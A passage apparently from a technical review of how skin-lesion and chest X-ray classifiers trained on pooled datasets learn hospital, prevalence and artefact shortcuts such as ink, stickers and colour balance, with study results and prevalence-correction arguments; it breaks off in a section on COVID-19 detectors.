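For monitored moles, it is probably wrong to assume that a lesion's appearance means the same at every source, though the assumption simplifies the arithmetic. Pham and colleagues review a comparison of 206 melanomas in which readers recognised 78.6% of those diagnosed at a first visit, but only 40.8% of those found during monitoring when they saw a single follow-up image. The rest of the monitored melanomas had not developed the usual signs and stood out only beside an earlier picture. *New Trends in Dermoscopy to Minimize the Risk of Missing Melanoma* cites an older study in which 56 of 63 melanomas found by digital monitoring showed no evidence of melanoma by standard dermoscopic criteria.

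Suppose, for illustration, that one in five harmless lesions also looks like a melanoma in both settings. A suspicious appearance would then have a likelihood ratio of about 3.9 at a first visit and 2.0 during monitoring. For a harmless appearance, the ratios would be about 0.27 and 0.74, so it is much less reassuring for a monitored mole.

The harmless lesions probably differ as well. All the Queensland nevi went to a pathologist, so many of them must have looked worrying. The MoleMax nevi looked atypical enough to watch but not to remove. "Nevus" therefore covers a different range of appearances in each collection, and a network that recognises the source can learn to interpret the same features differently for each one.

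The figures in the table above are therefore only a rough guide to size. The MoleMax images have such low starting odds of melanoma that even a large error in the likelihood ratio would leave their melanoma probabilities far below those of the other three collections. But the error goes in one direction. A network that learned what melanoma looks like from obvious cases, and also learned to give lower melanoma scores to MoleMax images, would give very low scores to the early melanomas that the follow-up programme is meant to find.

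### When local prevalence is useful information

A serious objection to treating all of this as a fault is that prevalence, the share of a site's images that carry a given diagnosis, is real information that doctors use all the time. A dermatologist in a follow-up clinic is right to think that a given mole is probably harmless. By Bayes' rule, a classifier that ignored the low melanoma rate among monitored moles would overstate each mole's risk.

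Endoscopy shows what happens when prevalence is left out. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest to detect early cancerous changes in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which acid reflux alters the lining of the gullet. The organisers scored the entries on 100 images without these changes for every image with them, roughly the ratio in routine surveillance. Several entries separated the two groups well, but for most of them only a small share of the flagged images showed cancerous changes. If a detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, about nine in ten of its alarms are correct when half the images show disease, but only about one in twelve are correct when the ratio is 100 to 1.

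Jones and Glocker also prove that if test images come from the same distribution as the training images, a method that strips group information from a network's features cannot remove anything the network would have used without reducing its performance. Hiding the source from a skin classifier can therefore only lower its score on a random split of HAM10000 or leave it unchanged.

Using local prevalence is therefore justified when a classifier serves the same clinic that supplied its training images, under the same referral pattern, and its users know that the score already includes the local rate. For a Vienna network that scored only the department's own follow-up patients, 0.6% would be the right starting prevalence if the archive's prevalence matched the clinic's. That match is doubtful because the curators kept only a selection of the images.

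The last condition, that users know the score already reflects context, is easy to overlook. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, argue that hidden use of context does no harm when a system acts alone, but can mislead a clinician who already has the same context. They simulated such a clinician by combining an X-ray network's fracture score with the patient's data as though the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The loss is small, but AUC measures only ranking, so it would not show whether the probabilities had become too extreme. In dermatology, a doctor who lowers a score of 1.2% because monitored moles are rarely malignant counts that rarity twice, since the score already reflects it.

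The rule misleads when a device from the training data is used in a new setting. For example, at a new clinic where 5% of photographed lesions are melanomas, a lesion with a likelihood ratio of 2 has a true melanoma probability of 9.5%. For the same patients, the network's estimate would be too high, at 34%, if the clinic's pictures resemble Vienna's current database, and too low, at 1.2%, if they resemble the MoleMax images.

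This situation is realistic because clinics with different kinds of patients can use the same make of device. Rotemberg and colleagues note that the Barcelona hospital also uses the MoleMax HD and contributed both monitored and surgically removed lesions. A change of equipment within one clinic would have a similar effect, raising or lowering all its patients' scores at once. A change in the mix of patients is harder to notice because the images look the same as before. If a follow-up clinic began imaging urgent referrals on its usual machine, the network would still treat them as low-risk monitored moles.

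Correcting for a known change in prevalence is simple in principle. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, trained networks for 30 medical image tasks and tested them on sets with increasingly unequal classes. The predicted probabilities became less reliable as the class proportions moved away from those in the development data, and thresholds tuned on that data did not suit the new proportions. Their remedy readjusts the scores using an estimate of the new clinic's prevalence, without labelled images from that clinic. It reduced the average penalty for wrong decisions by 25%. Of 53 earlier publications on the same datasets, only one mentioned such recalibration.

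But a single correction assumes a single training prevalence. HAM10000 as a whole is 11.1% melanoma, so correcting for a clinic with 5% multiplies the odds by 0.42. The two scores for the imaginary lesion would become 18% and 0.5%, neither of which is close to 9.5%. The correction fails because the network has already applied a different prevalence for each device, which users cannot see and did not choose. A classifier that scored only the lesion, with the local rate added as a separate, visible number, could use prevalence and still be moved to another clinic, but the unequal likelihood ratios would remain.

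### Prevalence, selection and labelling

Whether the link between a source and a diagnosis will hold elsewhere depends on what caused it. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) sort the causes into three types in *No Fair Lunch*. In a prevalence disparity, the disease occurs more often in the data for some groups than for others. In a presentation disparity, the same disease looks different in different groups. In an annotation disparity, the groups' labels follow different criteria. Each can arise directly or through selection, the process that decides who enters the dataset.

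Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, had earlier drawn up a similar list for differences between training data and later use, and treated selection separately. The two schemes fit the skin collections as follows:

| What differs between sources | Example | Term in Castro and colleagues | Term in Jones and colleagues | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
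| How often patients have the disease | Actinic keratoses in Queensland | Prevalence shift | Prevalence disparity | Reweight the images or correct the odds |
| Which lesions enter the dataset | Removed lesions in Queensland, monitored moles in MoleMax | Sample selection | May produce any of the three | Depends on the selection rule |
| How the disease looks | Melanomas found in follow-up lack the usual signs | Manifestation shift | Presentation disparity | Better data collection |
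| How doctors label it | Pathology or follow-up | Annotation shift | Annotation disparity | Relabel by one standard |

Selection is the hardest difference to handle, because its effect depends on what determined which images were included. Castro and colleagues show that if inclusion depends only on the diagnosis, selection changes the prevalence, which Bayes' rule can correct. If inclusion depends on both the image and the diagnosis, selection can create an association between them that does not exist in the population. In their example, patients get a skin biopsy only if dermoscopy raises suspicion, so a dataset of biopsied lesions does not represent pigmented lesions in general. HAM10000 combines one such dataset with another in which most lesions were not biopsied.

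*Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis* (Bissoto, 2024) diagrams the same problem for dermoscopy. A hospital's way of taking images leaves artefacts in them, and the hospital's participation in the dataset ties its procedures to the biopsy diagnoses. Choosing which hospitals and which of their lesions to include is enough to create this link, even if the dermatoscope never influences a doctor's diagnosis.

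To tell whether the diagnosis causes the image or the image causes the label, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the picture beforehand. A label that experts assigned by looking at the picture would change, but a pathologist's report on removed tissue would not, so for tissue-based labels the disease explains the image. HAM10000 contains both types. Nearly all its MoleMax labels come from inspecting images, while all its Queensland labels come from tissue. The correction by Godau and colleagues requires the disease to cause the image, and these mixed labels do not fully meet that condition.

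Jones and colleagues suggest deciding which links to keep by asking whether each would still exist where the classifier will be used. The link between age and Alzheimer's disease passes this test because age raises the risk everywhere, so a brain scan classifier should use it. A link between race and biopsy results that arises from unequal access to dermatologists fails. The high rate of sun-related growths in Queensland would also hold at another practice in the region, but it would mislead a classifier used in Vienna. The low melanoma rate of the MoleMax images would hold only in another follow-up programme with similar rules for what to monitor and archive.

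Images and labels alone cannot settle such questions; someone has to know how the clinics collected the images. Jones and colleagues point out that, for any given dataset, one can construct opposing causal explanations that fit the observations equally well but require handling the data in opposite ways. Choosing the wrong explanation therefore means choosing the wrong correction. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), making images from different devices look alike can reduce the effects of equipment but will fail if the difference lies in prevalence.

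Neither approach would help with a wrong label. A melanoma that grew too slowly to change visibly within 1.5 years would enter HAM10000 as a MoleMax nevus. In Queensland, where every lesion went to a pathologist, the same tumour would probably have entered as a melanoma. Such cases may be rare, but on a test set labelled by the same rules, a network that classified the tumour as benign would be scored as correct.

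## What classifiers trained on pooled skin images learn

Researchers have studied what networks trained on pooled images rely on by hiding the lesion and measuring the remaining accuracy, changing one feature of an image while keeping the lesion the same, and testing networks trained on one hospital's images on images from another. Most of this work tests a single cue or a change of hospital, which is not quite the same as testing whether a network uses the clinic an image came from to classify it.

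### Classifying with the lesion covered

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, trained the same type of network on four versions of the same images. The first was complete, and the second had the lesion blacked out but its outline still visible. In the third, a black rectangle also hid the outline. In the fourth, the rectangle measured at least 250×250 pixels in a 299×299 image, covering 70% of the picture and leaving a frame about 25 pixels wide around a centred lesion. They trained and tested each network on the same version, so it could learn from whatever remained.

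Bissoto and colleagues used 2,594 images from the ISIC archive and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. They split each collection at random ten times, with 70% for training. They also trained on all the ISIC images and tested on the whole Atlas.

The AUC fell as Bissoto and colleagues removed more information from the images, but it was still above 0.67 with 70% of the picture hidden. A network that received only black images scored 0.50, which is chance. Bissoto and colleagues took the 0.67 benchmark from an earlier study, in which 157 German dermatologists reached that AUC on 100 ISIC images. The dermatologists judged different images, so chance is the more useful comparison. Networks trained on ISIC images scored lower overall when tested on the Atlas, but their scores followed the same pattern.

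A second experiment instead gave networks extra medical information. The ISIC images came with maps of five structures that dermatologists look for, such as pigment networks and streaks. Adding these maps to the complete images did not improve the AUC. Networks given only the marked structures and the lesion's outline did worse than networks given only the surrounding skin. The maps may have been less useful than they seem because they show where a structure is but not whether it looks regular, which matters a great deal for diagnosis.

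Bissoto and colleagues concluded that the networks relied on traces of image acquisition and other dataset bias. They thought it unlikely that the edges of the pictures hold real medical information, because the standard checklists for diagnosing melanoma do not use anything there. This argument is weak because checklists contain what doctors can judge reliably by eye, and other features may still be correlated with melanoma. Spots and widened vessels on the surrounding skin reflect age and sun damage, and the melanoma patients in the 2020 ISIC set were about eight years older on average than the others. Hair and skin grooves also give some indication of the body part. A network that estimates a patient's age from a strip of skin has learned something about risk that would hold in any clinic.

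The covering also left some information about the lesion. The researchers covered any lesion too large for the 250-pixel square with a larger rectangle, so the network could recognise the largest lesions. Each cover was centred on the lesion, so its position showed where the lesion lay in the frame.

The test on the Atlas complicates the case for a site effect. Recognising the ISIC clinics would help a network little on a teaching collection from elsewhere, unless the equipment happened to match. The network's success on the Atlas suggests that it relied on something the two collections share, which could be real information in the skin, the remaining clues about size, or a common habit such as placing rulers beside worrying lesions. Bissoto and colleagues favoured a shared bias, but their design cannot separate these explanations.

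Repeating the experiment on pictures from one clinic and one device would help show whether the surrounding skin carries real risk information. If it does, the AUC should stay above chance, whereas an effect that came from differences between clinics should disappear. The pictures would also have to be free of ink and rulers, since doctors within a single clinic use these on only some lesions.

A network trained on just the skin around a lesion has nothing else to learn from, whereas one trained on complete images may get most of its score from the lesion. Even a clean result from the first network would therefore show only that the label can be partly predicted without the lesion. To find out what a normally trained network uses, researchers have to change its input and see whether the output changes.

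### Ink on the skin

Doctors often mark a lesion with purple ink before they remove it. For *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), researchers photographed the same 130 lesions without ink and then again after drawing on the skin with a gentian violet marker. They also cropped the marked pictures by hand to leave only the lesion. A network with European approval as a medical device, trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, scored all three sets:

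| Version of the picture | Sensitivity (23 melanomas) | Specificity (107 nevi) | Nevi wrongly flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| With ink, cropped to the lesion | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

Because the lesions and patients were the same, the ink is by far the most likely cause of the extra false alarms. Ordinary variation between photographs would raise some scores and lower others, but here the scores rose.

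The AUC fell much less than the specificity because ink raised the scores of nevi and melanomas alike, so most melanomas still ranked above most nevi. A clinic that marked every lesion before photographing it could measure an AUC of 0.92 while its classifier flagged more than half of the nevi. A source that adds a fixed amount to the log odds of every image would have the same effect, and measuring only the AUC within one clinic would not reveal it.

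The study has only 23 melanomas, so its estimates of sensitivity are imprecise. The network also did better on the cropped pictures than on the unmarked ones, which suggests that something else around the lesion had misled it or that closer framing helped. The researchers suggest that ink was common in the melanoma images used for training, which would explain the association, but the experiment did not test this or whether the network had learned anything about particular clinics. Marking habits differ between clinics, so the output of a network that reacts to ink will probably differ between them too, even if ink was not tied to a clinic in its training data.

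### Stickers from a study of children

Coloured stickers are more closely tied to one source. Researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford found this using MONET, a model trained to match skin images with descriptions on about 105,000 image-text pairs from medical articles and textbooks. Given a phrase such as "ulcer" or "orange sticker", MONET scores how well each image fits it. Researchers can use these scores to compare the benign and malignant images in a dataset without labelling every feature by hand.

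Chanwoo Kim's team applied MONET to 71,242 ISIC images, of which 10,091 showed malignant lesions. Ulcers, erosions and a warty surface were among the features most associated with malignancy, as a dermatologist would expect. The feature most associated with benign lesions was an orange sticker. Kim, the lead author, explains in the Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* that doctors often used the stickers on children, whose lesions were mostly benign. This audit of the images shows that the shortcut was available but does not test whether any classifier used it.

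Most of the skin images that contain stickers come from SONIC, a study of moles in children that supplied more than 9,000 of the first 10,000 images in the ISIC archive. Every image with a sticker shows a benign lesion. The 2017 and 2019 ISIC challenge sets both contain some of these images, so networks trained on them could have learned to associate stickers with benign lesions. Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021) tested classifiers for this association in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*.

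Any reasonably accurate classifier will tend to give low melanoma scores to images with stickers, because the lesions beside stickers are benign. Reimers and colleagues therefore looked only at variation among images with the same diagnosis. They subtracted the average for that diagnosis from both the feature and the classifier's output, then checked whether the remainders were still related. They used a linear test, a test for more complicated relationships, and a test of whether a decision tree can predict one quantity from the other. They counted a feature as used if at least two of the three tests found a link.

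They examined 23 outputs. Fifteen came from networks trained on the 2017 set to detect melanoma or a common benign keratosis, and eight from a small re-creation of the system that won the 2019 challenge, with one output per diagnosis. The results were:

| Feature | Outputs that depended on it |
|---|---|
| Coloured stickers | 22 of 23 |
| Patient's age | 20 of 23 |
| Skin colour | 14 of 23 |
| Colours within the lesion | 6 of 23 |
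| Patient's sex | 4 of 23 |
| Image's position in the archive | 2 of 23 |
| Lesion's orientation in the picture | 0 of 23 |

The same tests showed that all nine networks trained to detect melanoma on the 2017 set also used the lesion's asymmetry and border, which are features dermatologists use. The last two rows of the table are controls, chosen because they should contain little or no useful information.

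The stickers mark one sub-collection, so this is fairly direct evidence that classifiers use information about an image's source. But the method assumes that the feature of interest can be separated from everything else in the image, and Reimers and colleagues acknowledge that real features overlap. Children's moles may look more harmless than other benign lesions, so a network that ignored stickers could still give the lowest scores to moles with stickers beside them, which would look like dependence. Age probably explains less of the result here than it would in a mixed set, because so many of the test images came from the same study of children. Pasting stickers onto other images, or removing them from the SONIC images, would test this more directly.

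The two positive results for archive position are curious because the network never sees an image's archive number, so any link must come through something visible in the image. Images from the same source receive consecutive numbers in the ISIC archive. Both results concerned the melanoma and nevus outputs of the re-created 2019 winner, which trained on images from several hospitals, and they would fit a network that had learned differences between sources. However, Reimers and colleagues treated archive position as a near-meaningless control and ran this test only on HAM10000, where it is unclear whether the numbers follow the four sub-collections.

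### Background skin and colour balance

Ink and stickers are easy to name in advance. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, looked for influences without deciding beforehand what they might be. They audited five classifiers:

- DeepDerm, a re-creation of a well-known academic system, trained partly on ISIC images.
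- ModelDerm 2018, an academic system trained only on ordinary photographs taken without a dermatoscope.
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two phone apps whose training data are unknown.
- A classifier that follows the main design choices of the winner of the 2020 ISIC challenge, trained on ISIC images.

A second network, trained separately for each classifier, edited a picture into two similar versions, one that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant. These are called counterfactual images. Two dermatologists independently listed the differences between the versions without knowing which was which. They examined thousands of images, some dermoscopic and some ordinary photographs.

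Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference for all five classifiers, and most of them treated it as a sign of melanoma, as doctors do. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which it had never trained on. Brown spots on the surrounding skin raised the melanoma score of some classifiers and lowered that of others. Hair usually went with a benign score in dermoscopic images. Many image pairs also differed in how pink the background was, up to 42% for the 2020-style classifier, and the tint often covered the whole picture evenly, like a change of lighting.

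Colour is easy to change on its own, so DeGrave and colleagues tested this finding directly. They shifted the colours of 20,260 ISIC images by varying amounts and ran the classifiers again. Pinker images got lower melanoma scores from DeepDerm, by as much as 0.17 on average, and higher scores from Scanoma, as in the edited pairs.

This experiment has the same strength as the ink experiment, since the lesions stayed the same and only the colour changed. The shift resembles the white-balance correction in digital cameras, so two clinics with different camera settings could get different scores for the same mole. DeGrave and colleagues believe the dependence on lighting arose from spurious differences in how the training images were taken or processed.

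That explanation is plausible, but the audit cannot confirm it. A network might react to a pink tint because pink images came from a clinic with few melanomas, because redness is sometimes a genuine sign of disease, or because it is unstable when colours change. Only two of the five classifiers are known to have trained on ISIC images, and the audit did not compare networks trained on pooled images with those trained on a single source. DeepDerm and Scanoma moved in opposite directions, which suggests that at least one of them learned something specific to its training images, since a real sign of melanoma should push both the same way.

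The brown spots are harder to interpret. DeGrave and colleagues point out that they may indicate age or a history of sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma, though no established diagnostic guideline uses them. Skin colour is also hard to interpret in the tests by Reimers and colleagues. They measured it from a 10×10-pixel square in the top left corner of each image, where the colour depends on the lamp and camera as well as the patient. The 14 of 23 outputs that responded to this measure could therefore be responding to the patient's skin, the clinic's equipment, or both.

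How often a difference appears in the edited pairs is also an unreliable guide to its importance. That frequency depends on how easily the editing network can produce the change and how readily a dermatologist notices it, so a faint noise pattern that strongly affects the classifier's score could go unrecorded.

### Moving a network between Vienna and Barcelona

Images from different hospitals can differ in many features at once. The MONET team studied this using the two largest groups of images in the 2019 ISIC set, labelled as coming from the Medical University of Vienna and the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona. Malignant lesions made up 18% of the Vienna group (1,824 of 9,873 images) and 50% of the Barcelona group (6,097 of 12,302).

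The first group's name is misleading because the group must also include images from Queensland. It has 1,824 malignant images, but Vienna's three sub-collections of HAM10000 hold only about 1,000 images of cancers or possible cancers. The group's total of 9,873 images is also close to the whole of HAM10000. The comparison is therefore between one hospital and a dataset that combines two sites.

Of the features MONET scored, redness differed most between the groups in how it related to malignancy. Red images were more often malignant in the Barcelona group and more often benign in the Vienna group. *Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models* describes such differences between sources as crucial for understanding whether a classifier will work at another site. The reversal may come from the choice of lesions. The HAM10000 curators left out lesions without pigment, and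 many red skin cancers have little or no pigment, whereas the Barcelona group deliberately kept lesions that other datasets omit. Redness could also reflect lighting, which MONET's score does not separate from the colour of the skin.

The team then trained networks on each group and tested them on both:

| Training images | AUC on held-back images from the same group | AUC on the other group |
|---|---|---|
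| Vienna group | 0.885 | 0.707 |
| Barcelona | 0.844 | 0.741 |

To look for reasons, they grouped similar-looking test images into clusters and used MONET to describe the clusters with the most errors. Several of these clusters were reddish. In one, the network trained on the Vienna group classified 55 of 74 malignant Barcelona lesions as benign. The network trained on Barcelona made the opposite error in its worst cluster, classifying 103 of 197 benign lesions from the Vienna group as malignant.

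These errors are consistent with each network having learned what redness indicated at its own hospital, but also with the difference in prevalence. The odds of malignancy were 4.3 times higher in the Barcelona group, so a network trained on that group will call more lesions malignant wherever it is used, including lesions that are not red. The network trained on the Vienna group will call fewer malignant. Comparing reddish clusters with other clusters that had the same share of cancers would help separate the two effects.

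The team tested whether MONET could find a known cause of errors. In 100 trials, they trained networks on images in which a feature such as crusting appeared in every malignant lesion and no benign one, then reversed the pattern in the test images. The average AUC fell from 0.779 to 0.458, below chance. MONET ranked the planted feature first for at least one high-error cluster in 59% of the trials, and among the top three in 89%. Real differences between hospitals are rarely this clear-cut, and several of them change together.

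### Why a lower AUC does not prove that a network used the site

Prevalence alone cannot explain the lower AUCs, because changing the proportion of malignant images does not affect the AUC if the lesions look the same. The images or the lesions must therefore have differed. The new hospital's pictures may have had unfamiliar colours or sharpness. Its cancers may have been of different types or harder to recognise, or its doctors may have used a different standard for calling a mole benign. These differences would reduce accuracy even in a network that had never learned to recognise any site.

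The network trained only on Barcelona images cannot have learned that one hospital has more cancers than another, because it never saw another hospital during training. Its AUC still fell by 0.10. Differences between the three cameras used in Barcelona might have given it a smaller shortcut of the same kind, but the fall can be explained without one.

The network trained on the Vienna group had more opportunity to learn a shortcut, because its training images combined four sub-collections in which the source alone predicts melanoma with an AUC of 0.73. Part of its 0.885 AUC on images from its own group could come from recognising the source, which would not help on images from Barcelona. Its AUC fell by 0.18 there, which is consistent with this explanation. But Barcelona also receives difficult cases, and the network trained there reached only 0.844 on its own hospital's images, so harder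 lesions could account for some or all of the extra loss.

A network that scores well at a new site may still have learned shortcuts specific to its training sites. The winner of the 2018 ISIC challenge did better on images from institutions outside its training data, but if those images were easier, it could have scored higher there even without a shortcut that had helped it at the training institutions.

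Fogelberg, Chamarthi and colleagues (2023), in *Domain shifts in dermoscopic skin cancer datasets*, tried to separate some of these causes. They took the melanomas and nevi from HAM10000, the Barcelona images and the Sloan Kettering images, and divided each collection by the patient's age and the position of the lesion on the body. The shares of melanomas in the resulting groups, calculated from their counts, differ widely:

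| Lesions | HAM10000 | Barcelona | Sloan Kettering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trunk, arms and legs, over 30 | 9.9% | 41.3% | 30.6% |
| Trunk, arms and legs, 30 or younger | 4.5% | 8.1% | 8.0% |
| Head and neck, over 30 | 45.0% | 65.7% | 59.9% |
| Palms and soles, over 30 | 6.9% | 64.6% | not included |

Age and lesion location do not fully explain the differences between collections. For lesions on the palms and soles of patients over 30, the odds of melanoma are about 25 times as high in the Barcelona images as in HAM10000, but for younger patients' lesions on the trunk and limbs they are only about twice as high. Recognising the source could therefore help a network trained on both collections far more with the first group than with the second. An average over all lesions would hide this difference, and a correction that applied the same adjustment to every image from a hospital would not account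 for it.

The collections also look different when the diagnosis is the same. Fogelberg and colleagues compared 450 melanomas and 450 nevi from each collection and found clear differences in properties such as brightness, contrast, colour and blur. HAM10000 also differed from the others on two similarity measures, one calculated from the pixels and one from a network's internal features, and it was further from the Barcelona images than from the Sloan Kettering ones. This held for nevi and melanomas separately, so differing proportions of the two diagnoses cannot be the cause.

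They also trained a network to tell HAM10000 images from those of another group. As expected, it did poorly when both sets came from HAM10000, and it did better when the other set came from Barcelona or Sloan Kettering. This comes close to testing whether a network can identify a clinic. But they sampled only 100 images per group, with replacement, and did not use the result as their main measure because the archive contains duplicates. The network may have recognised differences in image size or processing rather than the dermatoscope.

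Finally, they trained a classifier to separate melanomas from nevi in HAM10000 and tested it on ten other groups. They also trained a second version with unlabelled images from each new group and a penalty for features that reveal which collection an image belongs to. The second version had a higher AUC on eight of the ten groups. The exceptions were the patients aged 30 or younger in HAM10000 and in the Sloan Kettering images. The gains imply that some features that separate the collections had been hurting the classifier. But the first version may not have used those features to predict the diagnosis from the hospital. All its labelled images came from HAM10000, so, as with the Vienna group, it could have learned such a rule only from the sub-collections within that dataset.

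### Foundation models for skin images

Since 2025, much of the research has moved to foundation models, large networks trained on many images and then adapted to particular tasks. One of these, PanDerm, was published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 and analyses skin images. MedUni Vienna's *New AI system for analysing skin diseases tested* reports that further studies are planned before doctors use PanDerm in the clinic.

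Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DermFM-Zero*, describe a successor trained in two stages. The model first learned from 3 million images without diagnoses by predicting hidden parts of each image from the rest. It then learned to match 1 million images with text that included diagnoses and patients' histories. The first stage does not reward the model for linking a clinic to a disease, although it may reward it for representing lighting and camera noise, which help to fill in the hidden parts. The second stage can create that link if certain diagnoses are more common in images from some sources. The final step of adapting a model to a pooled dataset can also create it.

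Yan and colleagues found that visible marks affected predictions made from the model's features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites those features as a long list of units, few of which are active for any one image. Many units correspond to a recognisable pattern, such as a pigment network or a part of the body. For ISIC images that contained rulers, purple ink or hair, they switched off the five units that responded most strongly to each while the system made its predictions. The AUC rose by 12% to 38%, depending on the type of mark.

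The size of these gains suggests that training on millions of images does not by itself stop rulers and ink from distorting a diagnosis. The gains were measured on images that contain the marks, so they do not show how much the model's overall accuracy depends on them. Switching off a unit may also remove more than its name implies, since the hair units, for example, might also respond to a region of the body. As in the ink experiment, the researchers changed the influence of a mark, not of a clinic. A device's noise or colour balance probably has no convenient name and might be spread over many units, so it would be harder to remove by switching off a handful.

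Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for such tests. In *A Hierarchical Benchmark of Foundation Models for Dermatology*, Yuceyalcin, Yilmaz and Temelkuran (2026) compared ten models, including PanDerm and MONET, on the 12,345 images of *DERM12345*, which come from several clinical sources in Turkey. They kept each model fixed and trained small classifiers on its features. The highest F1 score for separating malignant from benign lesions was 97.5%, while an older network trained on everyday photographs reached 94.5%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found, and here it is averaged over both classes in proportion to their size.

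The benchmark's training and test images came from different patients but probably from the same clinics, so a high score could partly reflect recognition of the clinic. Researchers could check whether the same fixed features encode the source by training a simple classifier to predict it from them, using only images of nevi. To find out whether the diagnosis depends on the source, they would then have to change the visual signs of the source while leaving the lesion unchanged, as the ink and colour experiments did for their cues.

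## Chest and bone X-rays pooled from several hospitals

X-ray researchers have run several tests that the skin literature still lacks. They have measured how accurately a network can identify the hospital an image came from, deliberately changed the disease prevalence in two hospitals' data, and compared training on images from one hospital with training on images from two. They could do this because chest X-rays are plentiful and a program can extract diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, so several public datasets hold more than 100,000 images each.

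### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three sources: the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of Indiana hospitals. The NIH images are the public ChestX-ray14 dataset. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana ones.

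A network trained to identify the hospital was correct for 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. The metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right were a strong clue, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty.

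Zech and colleagues then trained pneumonia detectors on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. They kept Indiana for testing only. The AUCs were:

| Training images | NIH test images | Mount Sinai test images | Both test sets pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but within each hospital it did about as well as a network trained there alone. The gain came from comparisons between patients at different hospitals. The published figures imply that about 74% of the pairs behind the pooled AUC consist of a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia and an NIH image without it. To reach 0.931, the network must have ranked the Mount Sinai image higher in nearly all of these pairs. A baseline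 that used only the source hospital scored 0.861.

With the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonias, the network wrongly flagged about 29% of the images without pneumonia in the pooled test set. When the threshold was set separately at each hospital to catch the same share, the network wrongly flagged 55% of such images at Mount Sinai and 77% at NIH.

The pooled network's AUC on the Indiana images was 0.815, well below its internal test score of 0.931 but the highest of the three networks' scores on those images. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, and the confidence interval for the pooled network ran from 0.745 to 0.885. Pooling made the internal test score far too optimistic, but there is no sign that it made the network worse at a new hospital.

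The gap in prevalence came from differences in both patients and labelling. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai images also counted a report as positive even if the radiologist only raised pneumonia as a possibility. A network that recognised the hospital could exploit both differences.

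### Changing only the prevalence

To isolate the effect of prevalence, Zech and colleagues drew five new sets of 20,000 patients, half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai. Pneumonia affected 5% of every set overall, but its distribution between the hospitals varied. The last column gives the AUC of a source-only baseline, calculated from the prevalences on the assumption that the test images kept the same proportions:

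| Prevalence at NIH | Prevalence at Mount Sinai | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana | AUC from the hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 | 0.76 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.76 |

The internal AUC rose with the imbalance in prevalence, whichever hospital had the higher prevalence. The Indiana AUC fell as the internal AUC rose, and the two agreed only when prevalence was equal. This is the best evidence in the X-ray literature that unequal prevalence inflates the internal score, because the researchers controlled prevalence. The decline at Indiana is less certain, since the confidence intervals there are wide and overlap.

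A single hospital can contain the same confound. Most of Mount Sinai's portable scans came from inpatient wards, which used Konica Minolta machines, and the rest came from the emergency department, which used Fujifilm ones. A network identified the department correctly for all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The emergency department's files had inverted colours, so air appeared white, and carried distinctive text. The researchers noticed these features only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand.

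### COVID-19 images from separate sources

During the first year of the pandemic, many groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. Hospitals had released few images of the disease, so the groups took positive cases from one collection and negative cases from another. This is the extreme form of the problem because, in the posterior odds rule, the starting odds of disease are infinite at one source and zero at the other. The appearance of the lungs cannot change the answer, and a network can reach an AUC of 1 just by recognising the source.

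DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt this set-up in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They took 408 positive X-rays from a public repository, which had collected them largely from figures in scientific articles, and took the negative images from ChestX-ray14. Networks trained on these images did very well on held-back images from the same sources but, by the researchers' account, lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

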